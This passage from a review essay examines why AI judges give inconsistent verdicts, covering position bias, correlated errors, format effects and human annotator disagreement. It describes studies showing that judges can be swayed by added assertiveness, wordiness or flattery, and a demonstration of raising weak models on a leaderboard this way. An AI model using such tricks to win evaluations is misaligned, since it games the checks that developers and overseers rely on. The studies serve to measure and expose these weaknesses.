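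Every judge was more consistent on distant pairs than on close ones, as the noise view predicts. But a judge that guessed on near-ties would favour the first text about as often as the second, and five of the six judges strongly favoured one position on the school texts. GPT-5.4 mini picked the first text in 97% of its contradictions on the school texts, but in only 3% on the essays. A developer who showed each pair in only one order would have put this bias into the ranking. Gemma 3 4B's contradictions were hardly random either, and they occurred on more than half of the most distant pairs, where noise alone should rarely cause them.

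Across the twelve combinations of judge and collection, consistency on distant pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlation for overall consistency was 0.56, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.20). Brocai and Becker conclude that overall consistency is too noisy to use for choosing a judge.

Twelve points are too few to show that overall consistency doesn't matter. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.56 from twelve points is compatible with anything from no relationship to a correlation of about 0.86. The points also aren't independent, since each judge appears twice. In the published figures, the correlation between overall consistency and ranking accuracy varies from about 0.4 within the school texts to about 0.8 within the essays. Consistency on distant pairs correlates more strongly with accuracy in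 both collections, at about 0.8 for the school texts and nearly 1 for the essays. It is therefore the more promising measure, although six judges per collection are too few to make either figure precise.

Feng and colleagues found a much closer link between contradictions and errors (0.88). Their judges differed more in ability, and they used answers written by language models, whereas people wrote all the texts in Brocai and Becker's test. Brocai and Becker chose these collections because every text has a human score, and they accept that the results may not carry over to leaderboards or question answering.

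### Cycles in longer lists

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, June 2026) seems to contradict the noise view. The researchers asked three small models (from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with seven or eight billion parameters) to decide which of two households was more vulnerable to homelessness, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. They then counted circular triples (A over B, B over C, C over A).

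Pokharel and colleagues proved that circular triples should become rare in long lists if the judge follows a Bradley-Terry model with equal gaps between neighbours. Most triples in a long list contain items that are far apart, and the judge almost never misorders those. The share of circular triples should fall with the square of the list's length, so doubling the list should cut the share to about a quarter. In the real data, the share stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew. Their published consistency scores imply a share of between 2% and 5%, compared with 25% for coin flips. They concluded that the models' errors do not depend on the gap between two cases in the way the Bradley-Terry model requires.

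The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. To make lists of different lengths, the researchers drew random subsets of between 10% and 78% of the cases and compared them with the full set. A triple in a random subset is a random triple from the full set, so the expected share of circular triples is the same at every length, whatever process produced the verdicts. Even a perfect Bradley-Terry judge would have given a flat line. The predicted fall depends on the gap between neighbours staying fixed, so that a longer list covers a wider range of quality. Random subsets cover roughly the same range whatever their size, so the gaps shrink as cases are added.

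A better test would check whether the circular triples mostly involve cases of similar priority, and would rule out position bias. Pokharel and colleagues used a single comparison of each pair, in random order, so a bias towards the first position could create cycles by itself. When Brocai and Becker combined both orders and allowed ties, strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge. Nearly all the remaining intransitivity involved two ties and a winner, a pattern that small differences can produce without any real contradiction.

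### Which errors cancel

The noise view has some support from errors that are large but affect every model similarly. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine language models answer 400 trivia questions, and thirteen judges mark each answer correct or incorrect. One judge was a string-matching program called "contains", which accepted an answer if a reference answer appeared somewhere in it. It agreed with people only moderately, at 0.64 on Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does, and it scored every model between 10 and 22 percentage points too low. Even so, its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, with only one pair of adjacent models swapped.

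Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, made the opposite mistake and scored every model too high. Its agreement with people was only 0.66, but its rank correlation was 0.98, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. A judge that is too strict or too lenient can still rank models correctly if its bias is the same for all of them. Llama 3 70B agreed with people much more closely (0.88) but had a slightly lower rank correlation (0.93).

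Gemma 2B's errors as a judge differed between models, and its rank correlation was 0.71. It scored one version of Llama 2 about 17 points too high and another about 15 points too low. The task also made ranking easy, because each question had a reference answer and the models' scores, as judged by people, ranged from 56% to 91.5%. Thakur and colleagues' result may not hold for ratings from 1 to 7. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that if a judge treats all models alike, its scores are enough to recover their order when there are only two possible marks, but not necessarily when there are three or more.

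Averaging over several judges helps with errors that differ between them. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the standard formula for the variance of the average error of $k$ judges, when each judge's error has variance $\sigma_e^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error}) = \sigma_e^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right].$$

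If the judges' errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), averaging nine judges reduces the variance to a ninth. If the correlation is 0.39, averaging nine reduces it only to 46%, and no number of judges can bring it below 39%. A bias that all judges share equally does not appear in the variance, and averaging does not reduce it. For the same reason, averaging over both orders of a pair does not remove a preference for longer answers, which favours the same answer both times, although it does remove a constant position bias, which favours each answer once.

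The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Because the models tended to make the same mistakes, the panel was worth

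$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes. Its majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%). All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A smaller test on preference pairs gave a similar figure, 2.0 effective votes.

The judges' errors seem to overlap mostly because of something the models have in common, and more votes from similar models won't remove that overlap. Someone who holds the noise view might instead attribute it to the judges facing the same hard items. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. If shared difficulty were the cause, the correlation between the judges' errors should have survived, but it fell from 0.39 to 0.06. The test sorted items into only three levels of difficulty,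 so difficulty may explain somewhat more of the overlap than this result suggests.

### When most pairs are near-ties

A collection of student essays contains good and bad work, so a judge that handles only pairs that differ widely in quality can still produce a useful ranking. Few pairs differ that much when developers compare a new model with its closest competitors, or compare several answers from one model, as in Feng and colleagues' hard pairs. Brocai and Becker accept that near-ties will matter more as judges improve and when leaderboards compare closely matched models. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search systems, lists as an open question whether AI judges can reliably detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems.

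Landesberg measured the problem for best-of-n by having GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, with three of the four coming from the same Llama model. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The higher figure mostly reflected differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. These differences accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. Each wrong choice between near-equal answers may lose little, but best-of-n works by collecting those small gains.

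*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), a preregistered study from November 2026, tested whether judges can disagree with people on many answers and still rank models as people do. Five judges compared answers from nine models in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, each of which already had a vote from the user. Han and Kim predicted that a typical judge would agree poorly with individual votes but reach a rank correlation above 0.8. Agreement was poor, with a median kappa of 0.22, though some of this was to be expected because a single user's vote is a noisy standard. The median rank correlation was 0.67, lower than predicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both reached 0.89, each ordering two of the 36 pairs of models differently from the voters. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.17 and ordered fifteen pairs differently.

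Some of these differences fit the noise view, because the voters had no statistically clear favourite in 10 of the 33 pairs with enough votes to compare. Han and Kim therefore also looked at the 23 pairs where the voters' preference was at least ten percentage points from an even split. If the judges' errors were independent noise, a modest number of verdicts should have been enough to match the voters on these pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably matched the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs with only 25 verdicts each. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna failed to match them reliably on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with up to 100 verdicts.

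GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result, and votes measure what users like, not which answer is correct. But GPT-6 Luna's disagreements with the voters leaned toward Anthropic's models, which it scored 24.5 percentage points higher than the voters did when those models faced another company's. More verdicts from GPT-6 Luna would only have measured that preference more precisely.

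## View two: the format and the judge steer the verdict

The second view holds that much inconsistency is systematic error, like GPT-6 Luna's preference for Anthropic's models. On this view, the form of the question and the habits of the judge push verdicts towards certain answers, so a rating and a comparison may disagree because something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, affects one of them more. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that changed an answer's style but not its content.

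### Adding a distractor to an answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, define a distractor as a feature that has no bearing on the criterion the judge is supposed to apply. Let $p(y)$ be how well answer $y$ meets the criterion, $y_f$ the same answer with the feature added, and $R$ the judge's verdict on prompt $x$. The distractor has worked if

$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p) \quad \text{although} \quad p(y) = p(y_f).$$

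For example, an answer with three paragraphs meets the criterion "exactly three paragraphs" whether its tone is hesitant or confident. The researchers used three distractors: assertiveness, wordiness (dense sentences and technical vocabulary) and flattery. The judges were four open models from 2024, two Llama and two Qwen. Each judge rated answers from 1 to 7 and also compared pairs of answers in both orders, where it could declare a tie.

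In the fixed-quality design, each of 400 prompts combined a question with three formatting instructions that a program could check. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three, then produced versions with a distractor added. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

| Judge | Ties in comparisons | Ties in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
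| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

When comparing the two versions, the judges almost always named a winner and tended to prefer the version with the distractor. Assertiveness had the strongest effect on the larger judges, while the smaller ones often favoured the wordier answer.

In the variable-quality design, GPT-4 wrote one response that followed all three instructions and others that broke one, two or three of them, so the better response was known. The judges usually identified it in both formats, especially when the worse response broke several instructions. Tripathi and colleagues then made only the worse responses more assertive. The two larger judges' comparisons became much less accurate when the worse response broke one or two instructions, but their ratings hardly changed.

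For a more natural test, the researchers turned to MT-Bench, using answers from six models to its 80 questions. They recorded which answer each judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer with a distractor, and asked the judge again. The rewriting prompt told o3-mini not to alter facts or correct mistakes. These are the shares of verdicts that flipped, averaged over the four judges:

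| Added to the losing answer | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordiness | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattery | 9.7% | 34.9% |

A larger judge was not reliably safer. Llama 3.3 70B changed 38% of its comparisons and Llama 3.2 3B changed 33%.

The 35% figure probably includes some flips that the distractor did not cause. The baseline was the original answer, not a neutral rewrite, and o3-mini writes far better than several of the models whose answers it edited, so some answers may have become clearer. MT-Bench also has no criterion that makes tone irrelevant, so a judge could reasonably count a supportive tone in favour of some answers.

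The low figure for ratings could mean that ratings resist distractors, or that they are too coarse to register small changes, good or bad. When Landesberg's GPT-5 judge compared answers, it detected real differences that its ratings had missed. The variable-quality design gives the best evidence that ratings resist distractors, because the ratings there still placed the better answer first.

### Moving up a leaderboard by sounding confident

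Tripathi and colleagues also showed how a developer could exploit the effect. They ranked the six MT-Bench models by Elo score, which is calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and ranked all six again. When Llama 3.3 70B compared answers directly, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B all rose considerably. The ranking changed much less when the researchers derived wins from its ratings of individual answers.

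However, the ranking from ratings initially placed GPT-4 among the bottom three, below Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model. Its stability is therefore a poor reason to use it, because a leaderboard needs to start in roughly the right order as well as be hard to manipulate.

A judge's preference between two answers can also depend on which other answers it sees. In a smaller test, Llama 3 judges ranked three answers, A, B and C, and then ranked A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 10.5% of cases for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model. The rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5% when the replaced answer came first in the list. Under the Bradley-Terry model, replacing C with D should not change the probability that A ranks above B. Some of the reversals may be noise, which the researchers could have measured by having the judges rank the same list twice.

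### People trust a confident answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that tone has a similar effect on people. They gave language models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the answers, a second rated their quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive they were. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

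The workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without any special instruction, but the researchers counted fewer. Random carelessness would not produce that pattern, although the researchers knew what they were testing, so their count is not a perfectly neutral standard.

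Assertiveness also correlated with the quality ratings (0.68), as did complexity (0.53). These correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison with the researchers' own error counts, because good answers may tend to sound confident.

Even when people were asked specifically about facts, their general impression of an answer affected their ratings. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they were instructed to judge facts in absolute terms.

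The workers scored the answers rather than choosing between them, and assertiveness still influenced them, so a rating scale alone does not remove its effect. But they saw two answers at a time, and the study cannot show whether rating each answer alone would have reduced that influence. This leaves open whether the advantage of ratings that Tripathi and colleagues found in AI judges extends to people.

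### Measuring consistency without correct answers

Answer position is the easiest distractor to study because swapping two answers doesn't change their content. If the winner changes, the judge is inconsistent, and we can tell this without knowing which answer is better. Feng and colleagues built a test suite called SAGE on this principle in December 2025. A judge compares all 15 pairs among six answers to a question, in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. When answer $i$ comes before answer $j$, let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge prefers $i$, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie.

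The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs on which the two orders do not give the same result:

$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\left[y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}\right].$$

The second, weak total order violation, is the count described earlier: the fewest verdicts that must change to fit a single ranking. If $p_{ij}$ is the verdict that ranking $O$ implies, then

$$\text{TOV} = \min_{O} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{1}\left[y_{ij} \neq p_{ij}\right].$$

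Suppose a judge's verdicts on answers A to F mostly fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E, F. On the pairs C–D and E–F, however, it picks whichever answer comes first. It also prefers C to A in both presentation orders, despite preferring A to B and B to C, which creates a cycle. Two of the 15 pairs are unstable, so IPI is 2/15, or 0.13. The cycle doesn't affect IPI, but it does add to TOV, which is 4. Repairing each unstable pair takes one changed verdict, and breaking the cycle takes two, one for each presentation order.

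Every unstable pair needs at least one change, so TOV can never be lower than 15 times IPI. For the AI judges, it is usually not much higher than that minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had an IPI of 0.072 on easy pairs, which implies at least 1.08 changes per question, and its TOV was 1.09. The two are nearly the same measure of sensitivity to order, so their agreement adds little independent support.

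The table gives results for five of the thirteen judges and for people, on the same easy and hard sets as before.

| Judge | Unstable pairs, easy | Unstable pairs, hard | Verdicts to change, hard (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 7.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 |
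| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.5 |

Inconsistency roughly tripled from the easy set to the hard set. (The abstract gives a rate of nearly a quarter of difficult cases for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, but that figure fits only Gemini.) The noise view predicts such a rise, since the hard pairs are closer in quality. IPI can't separate position bias from chance, because either can change a verdict between the two orders. But Feng and colleagues found that both measures stayed about the same at different temperatures. If random sampling were the main cause, a lower temperature should have reduced them.

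Twenty graduate-level annotators judged a sample of 50 questions. Because different people saw the two orders of each pair, the human figure of 33.2% does not show that any one annotator would change their mind a third of the time. On the other measure, people's unstable pairs account for at least 5.0 of the 6.5 changes on hard pairs, leaving about 1.5 from conflicts between pairs. That remainder is larger than for any of the thirteen AI judges, as one might expect if people with different standards judged different pairs.

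### Fixing the standard before judging

A judge may also contradict itself because it applies different standards to different pairs. It might reward brevity when one answer is long-winded, then reward detail when both are short. Feng and colleagues call this situational preference. To test for it, they had a judge write down its criteria once per question and apply the same list to every pair. On the hard set, this reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%.

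The gain supports the idea that shifting standards cause some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained. Other causes therefore seem likely, unless the judges wrote poor lists or failed to follow them. A fixed list can also make a judge consistently wrong, for example by giving too much weight to length.

Other changes to the procedure had mixed effects. With a panel of three strong judges, 24.5% of hard pairs were unstable, only slightly fewer than the 25.0% for the panel's best member alone. When several copies of a small Qwen model debated before giving a verdict, the share of unstable easy pairs rose from 12.9% to 33.4%. Debate with a larger Qwen model also made easy pairs less stable, but it reduced the share of unstable hard pairs from 64.9% to 51.8%. The same model can be a noticeably better or worse judge depending on how a developer sets it up.

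### Coarse scores and ambiguous ties

Wang and colleagues trace much of the inconsistency to how a judge's opinion is turned into a verdict. Their paper, TrustJudge, counts two kinds of inconsistency. The first is a conflict between ratings and comparisons, including cases where two answers tie in one but not the other. The second is a violation of transitivity among three answers, which occurs when A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, or when A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie. The paper reports the share of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one such violation. The share is higher for sets of five, partly because a set of five contains ten groups of three, while a set of four contains four.

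They attribute conflicts between formats to information lost in whole-number scores, and most violations among triples to ambiguous ties. The usual procedure records a tie whenever the winner changes with the order, even if the judge clearly favoured one answer overall. For ratings, they use a finer scale and weight the scores by probability, but this removed only part of the conflict. For comparisons, they add up the probabilities that the judge assigns to each outcome in the two orders.

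Suppose that when A comes first, the judge gives A a 70% chance of being better, B 20% and a tie 10%. When B comes first, it gives A 40%, B 50% and a tie 10%. Under the usual method, each answer gets one win and the pair counts as a tie. Adding the probabilities from both orders gives A 1.1, B 0.7 and a tie 0.2, so A wins.

| Judge | Sets of five with a violation, usual method | With added probabilities | Match with reference verdicts, usual method | With added probabilities |
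|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 17.8% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 8.5% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.2% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 6.0% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

Violations fell by two-thirds or more, but accuracy rose by only one to seven percentage points. Some of the fall is automatic, because a method that rarely returns a tie leaves few triples in which A ties with B and B ties with C. Some of the gain in accuracy may be automatic too. A tie counts as an error when the reference names a winner, so even choosing a winner at random would correct some of those errors.

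The judge's training also affects how often its ratings and comparisons conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason step by step, gave conflicting ratings and comparisons on 59% of pairs, compared with 30% for Llama 3.1 8B itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged the distilled model's ability to judge. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge specifically to make its ratings and comparisons agree, but this raised agreement only from 60.6% to 65.5% on their own benchmark.

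### A shared judgement with separate output stages

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models to find out why their verdicts change with the format. They propose that a model first forms a judgement that does not depend on the format, then passes it through an output stage specific to the requested format. In one of their examples, Gemma 3 12B read two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the prompt asked whether they were similar.

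The study covered five open models: Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The formats were ratings from 1 to 5 and labels such as "Yes" or "No". The study did not include comparisons between two separately rated answers, so its results are only indirect evidence about the conflict between ratings and comparisons.

To find the components involved, Feldhus and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that matched in length but called for different ratings. They measured how much each component's signal differed between the two prompts, and multiplied that difference by how strongly the signal affected the final rating. They then repeated the procedure with labels, which gave them one circuit (a set of connections that drives an output) for each format. They named the overlap the Latent Evaluator and the parts specific to one format the Task Formatters. For a grammar task in Gemma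 3 12B, they analysed 17 attention heads (components that move information between words). Three belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit.

To test whether these circuits produced the ratings, the researchers ran a model on the wrong prompt and restored the signals from the right one, a few connections at a time. Restoring 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in the rating in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task. Switching off the shared part of the circuits left the models unable to judge. In four of the five models, this generally damaged factual knowledge less than switching off an equally large random set of components, but in Gemma 3 12B the shared part was entangled with factual knowledge.

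In the most direct test, Feldhus and colleagues copied the activity of the shared part from a prompt that called for a top rating into one that called for a negative label. If the shared part carries the judgement, the label should become positive. The table shows how often it did.

| Model | Grammar | Inference | Similarity | Star reviews | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
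| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 4% | – | 0% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5% |

The transplant changed more than half of the labels in only seven of the 24 combinations tested, and five of those seven come from Qwen2.5 7B, which fits the proposal very well. Some of the other figures rest on 26 pairs or fewer. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to output stages that reject the transplanted pattern, particularly when several labels compete. A simpler explanation, which they acknowledge is possible, is that the supposedly shared activity depends on the format in those models. Nudging the activity along a single direction still shifted the output in cases where the full transplant failed, which favours their output-stage explanation.

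If they are right, the result partly supports the noise view's more favourable picture of AI judges, because the underlying judgement may be steadier than the printed verdict. The researchers read a rating directly from the shared part, and on small sets of preference data this rating beat the model's printed answer in four of five models. But a steady judgement can still be biased. If assertiveness alters the shared part, reading from it would make the bias more consistent, and the study did not test distractors.

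### Separating chance from persistent disagreement

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly can distinguish the two views more directly, because averaging the verdicts removes chance errors but not a consistent bias. Yagubyan did this in June 2026 with 29 questions and two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one. This flip rate was 2.9% on easy questions and 23.6% on hard ones, but Yagubyan defined difficulty by the flip rate itself, so the difference shows only that flips were concentrated in some questions.

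Setting the temperature to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Much of the variation was therefore chance, as the noise view holds. The effect of prompt wording looks less like chance. Switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, with each version repeated 20 times. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of 29 questions, but it had written all of the A answers, so it may have been favouring its own style rather than the position.

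Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, formally separated the two sources of error, although they studied shopping decisions rather than the quality of answers. In their August audit, six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, read a description of a person's tastes. For some questions, the models estimated how much the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. For others, they saw two priced offers and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two.

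Both kinds of question should lead to the same answer. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay $400 for flight X and $340 for flight Y, and the listed prices are $300 and $280. X is worth $100 more than its price and Y $60 more, so Y would have to be $40 cheaper to match X. If the model's output is that Y could cost $10 more and still match X, its two answers favour different flights.

Ford and colleagues write the $i$-th answer to question $c$ as

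$$Y^i(c) = m_c(U^\star) + \delta(c) + \varepsilon^i(c).$$

Here $m_c(U^\star)$ is the answer implied by the single set of values that best fits all the questions. The term $\varepsilon^i(c)$ is random error that averages out over repeats, and $\delta(c)$ is the discrepancy that remains. Under the noise view, $\delta(c)$ should be close to zero.

With 15 repeats of each question, the two methods gave statistically distinguishable results in 41.7% to 87.5% of 48 tests, depending on the model. Even after allowing for random error, they supported opposite choices in some tests, ranging from one of 48 (2.1%) for GPT-5.5 to six (12.5%) for Claude Opus 4.8.

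The 41.7% figure is for Qwen 3.6 27B, but Qwen isn't necessarily the most consistent model. It also had the largest average error for hotels, at 45% of the typical price, and widely scattered answers would make a persistent discrepancy harder to detect. As with ratings and comparisons, small disagreements were much more common than reversals. The audit included no human answers, so it can't show whether the models were less consistent than people or which method came closer to what a person wanted.

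### How often distractors decide ordinary comparisons

These experiments show that irrelevant features can change verdicts in a predictable direction, but not how often this happens when nobody has tampered with the answers. Tripathi and colleagues always added a strong distractor to the losing answer. In ordinary use, both answers may sound equally confident, particularly if the same model wrote them, or the better answer may sound more confident. A distractor that favours the better answer does not change the winner, although it may make the judge look more accurate than it is.

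The share of verdicts that a distractor changes depends on how often it favours the weaker answer and how often it then flips the verdict. If the weaker answer were much more assertive in one pair out of five, and the 35% flip rate held, assertiveness would change about 7% of verdicts. With one such pair in fifty, it would change under 1%. The studies measured the flip rate but not how common such pairs are.

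Researchers could estimate it by taking untouched pairs, rewriting both answers in the same tone and counting how many winners change. They would need neutral rewrites as a control. They would also need current judges, because the four in the distractor experiments date from 2024. Han and Kim's results for GPT-6 Luna suggest that a strong lean can affect ordinary comparisons with a 2026 judge too. But the results show only which companies' answers the judge favoured, not which features of the answers caused this.

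## Views three and four: people really disagree, or have no settled preference

The noise and distortion views both assume that a pair of answers has a correct verdict, which the annotator misses by chance or because of a bias. Views three and four drop that assumption for many pairs. On the third view, annotators disagree because they want different things, so developers should keep the disagreement in their data. On the fourth, some annotators had no preference until they had to give one, so developers should discard their labels or ask again in a better way. Both situations can produce the same split vote, so a developer who misjudges the cause may discard a minority's real preferences or train a model to respect preferences that nobody holds.

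### Pairs on which annotators split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for disagreement in two datasets of human judgements. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and reported whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. The researchers called a pair diverging if the annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. About 39% of pairs diverged. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a one-point gap between a person's ratings of the two answers as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. About 24% of its 12,000 pairs diverged.

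These figures are compatible with the noise view. Suppose four annotators have the same taste and each independently picks the better answer 88% of the time. All four will agree on only 60% of pairs ($0.88^4 + 0.12^4$) and split on the other 40%.

When annotators strongly prefer opposite responses, their disagreement is harder to explain as noise, because two nearly equal responses give nobody much reason for a strong preference. Zhang and colleagues found such disagreements on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The MultiPref figure is better evidence because its annotators chose the word "significantly" themselves. In HelpSteer2, a two-point gap between separate ratings counted as significant, and two one-point errors could produce that gap.

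To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each collection and listed ten causes, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each collection. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
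| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, garbled text and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

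Length was the most common cause of disagreement. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explained in 53 words that it depends on the person. One underspecified prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). The two answers interpreted the request differently, and both interpretations are fair. One described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other printed the program's command prompt and waited for input.

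Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and that most come from individual taste, not from annotators' mistakes. The table supports the first claim better than the second. The ten causes don't include guessing or failing to read the answer, so careless votes had to be assigned to another cause. Most pairs of answers differ in length or format, so coders can easily find a cause afterwards. It would be useful to check how often pairs on which everyone agreed differ in the same ways. The three coders also agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

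Underspecified prompts don't fit the claim about taste well. Most of the prompts came from real users, but crowd workers judged the answers. The user who typed the PostgreSQL request presumably knew what it meant, while the workers had to guess. They may have disagreed only because they lacked a fact about the user that one follow-up question would have supplied.

Even so, the findings make it risky to discard every split pair, as some developers do. The original release of HelpSteer2, for example, left out pairs with high disagreement. Keeping such pairs doesn't solve the problem by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models still score one answer in a split pair well above the other. They also found that AI-judge benchmarks can penalise models for refusing or for asking what the user meant.

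### Opinions that people do not have

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the debate about disagreement skips a step. Before deciding how to combine annotators' preferences, developers should check that the labels record preferences at all. They divide labels into four types, each with its own remedy:

| Type of label | Where it comes from | Suggested remedy |
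|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but must answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the task, or the question or scale fails | Fix the question or screen annotators |
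| Genuine preference | The annotator holds a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he analysed a survey that had put the same policy questions to the same Americans three times in four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 by chance. People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as accurately as those in the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the first interview should have been a worse predictor.

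Converse explained this by dividing the public into people with fixed opinions and people who answer at random. If a share $s$ has a fixed opinion, the chance that someone takes the same side twice is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}.$$

Setting this to 13/20 gives $s = 0.3$, so on a typical question only three people in ten would have had an opinion to report. The model almost perfectly fitted one question, on the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, but fitted the others less well. Converse also found that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview answered questions about it much more consistently, so bad wording probably didn't cause all the instability.

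Later surveys showed similar instability. Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that, in typical cases, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer again after six months. About 30% would have done so by chance.

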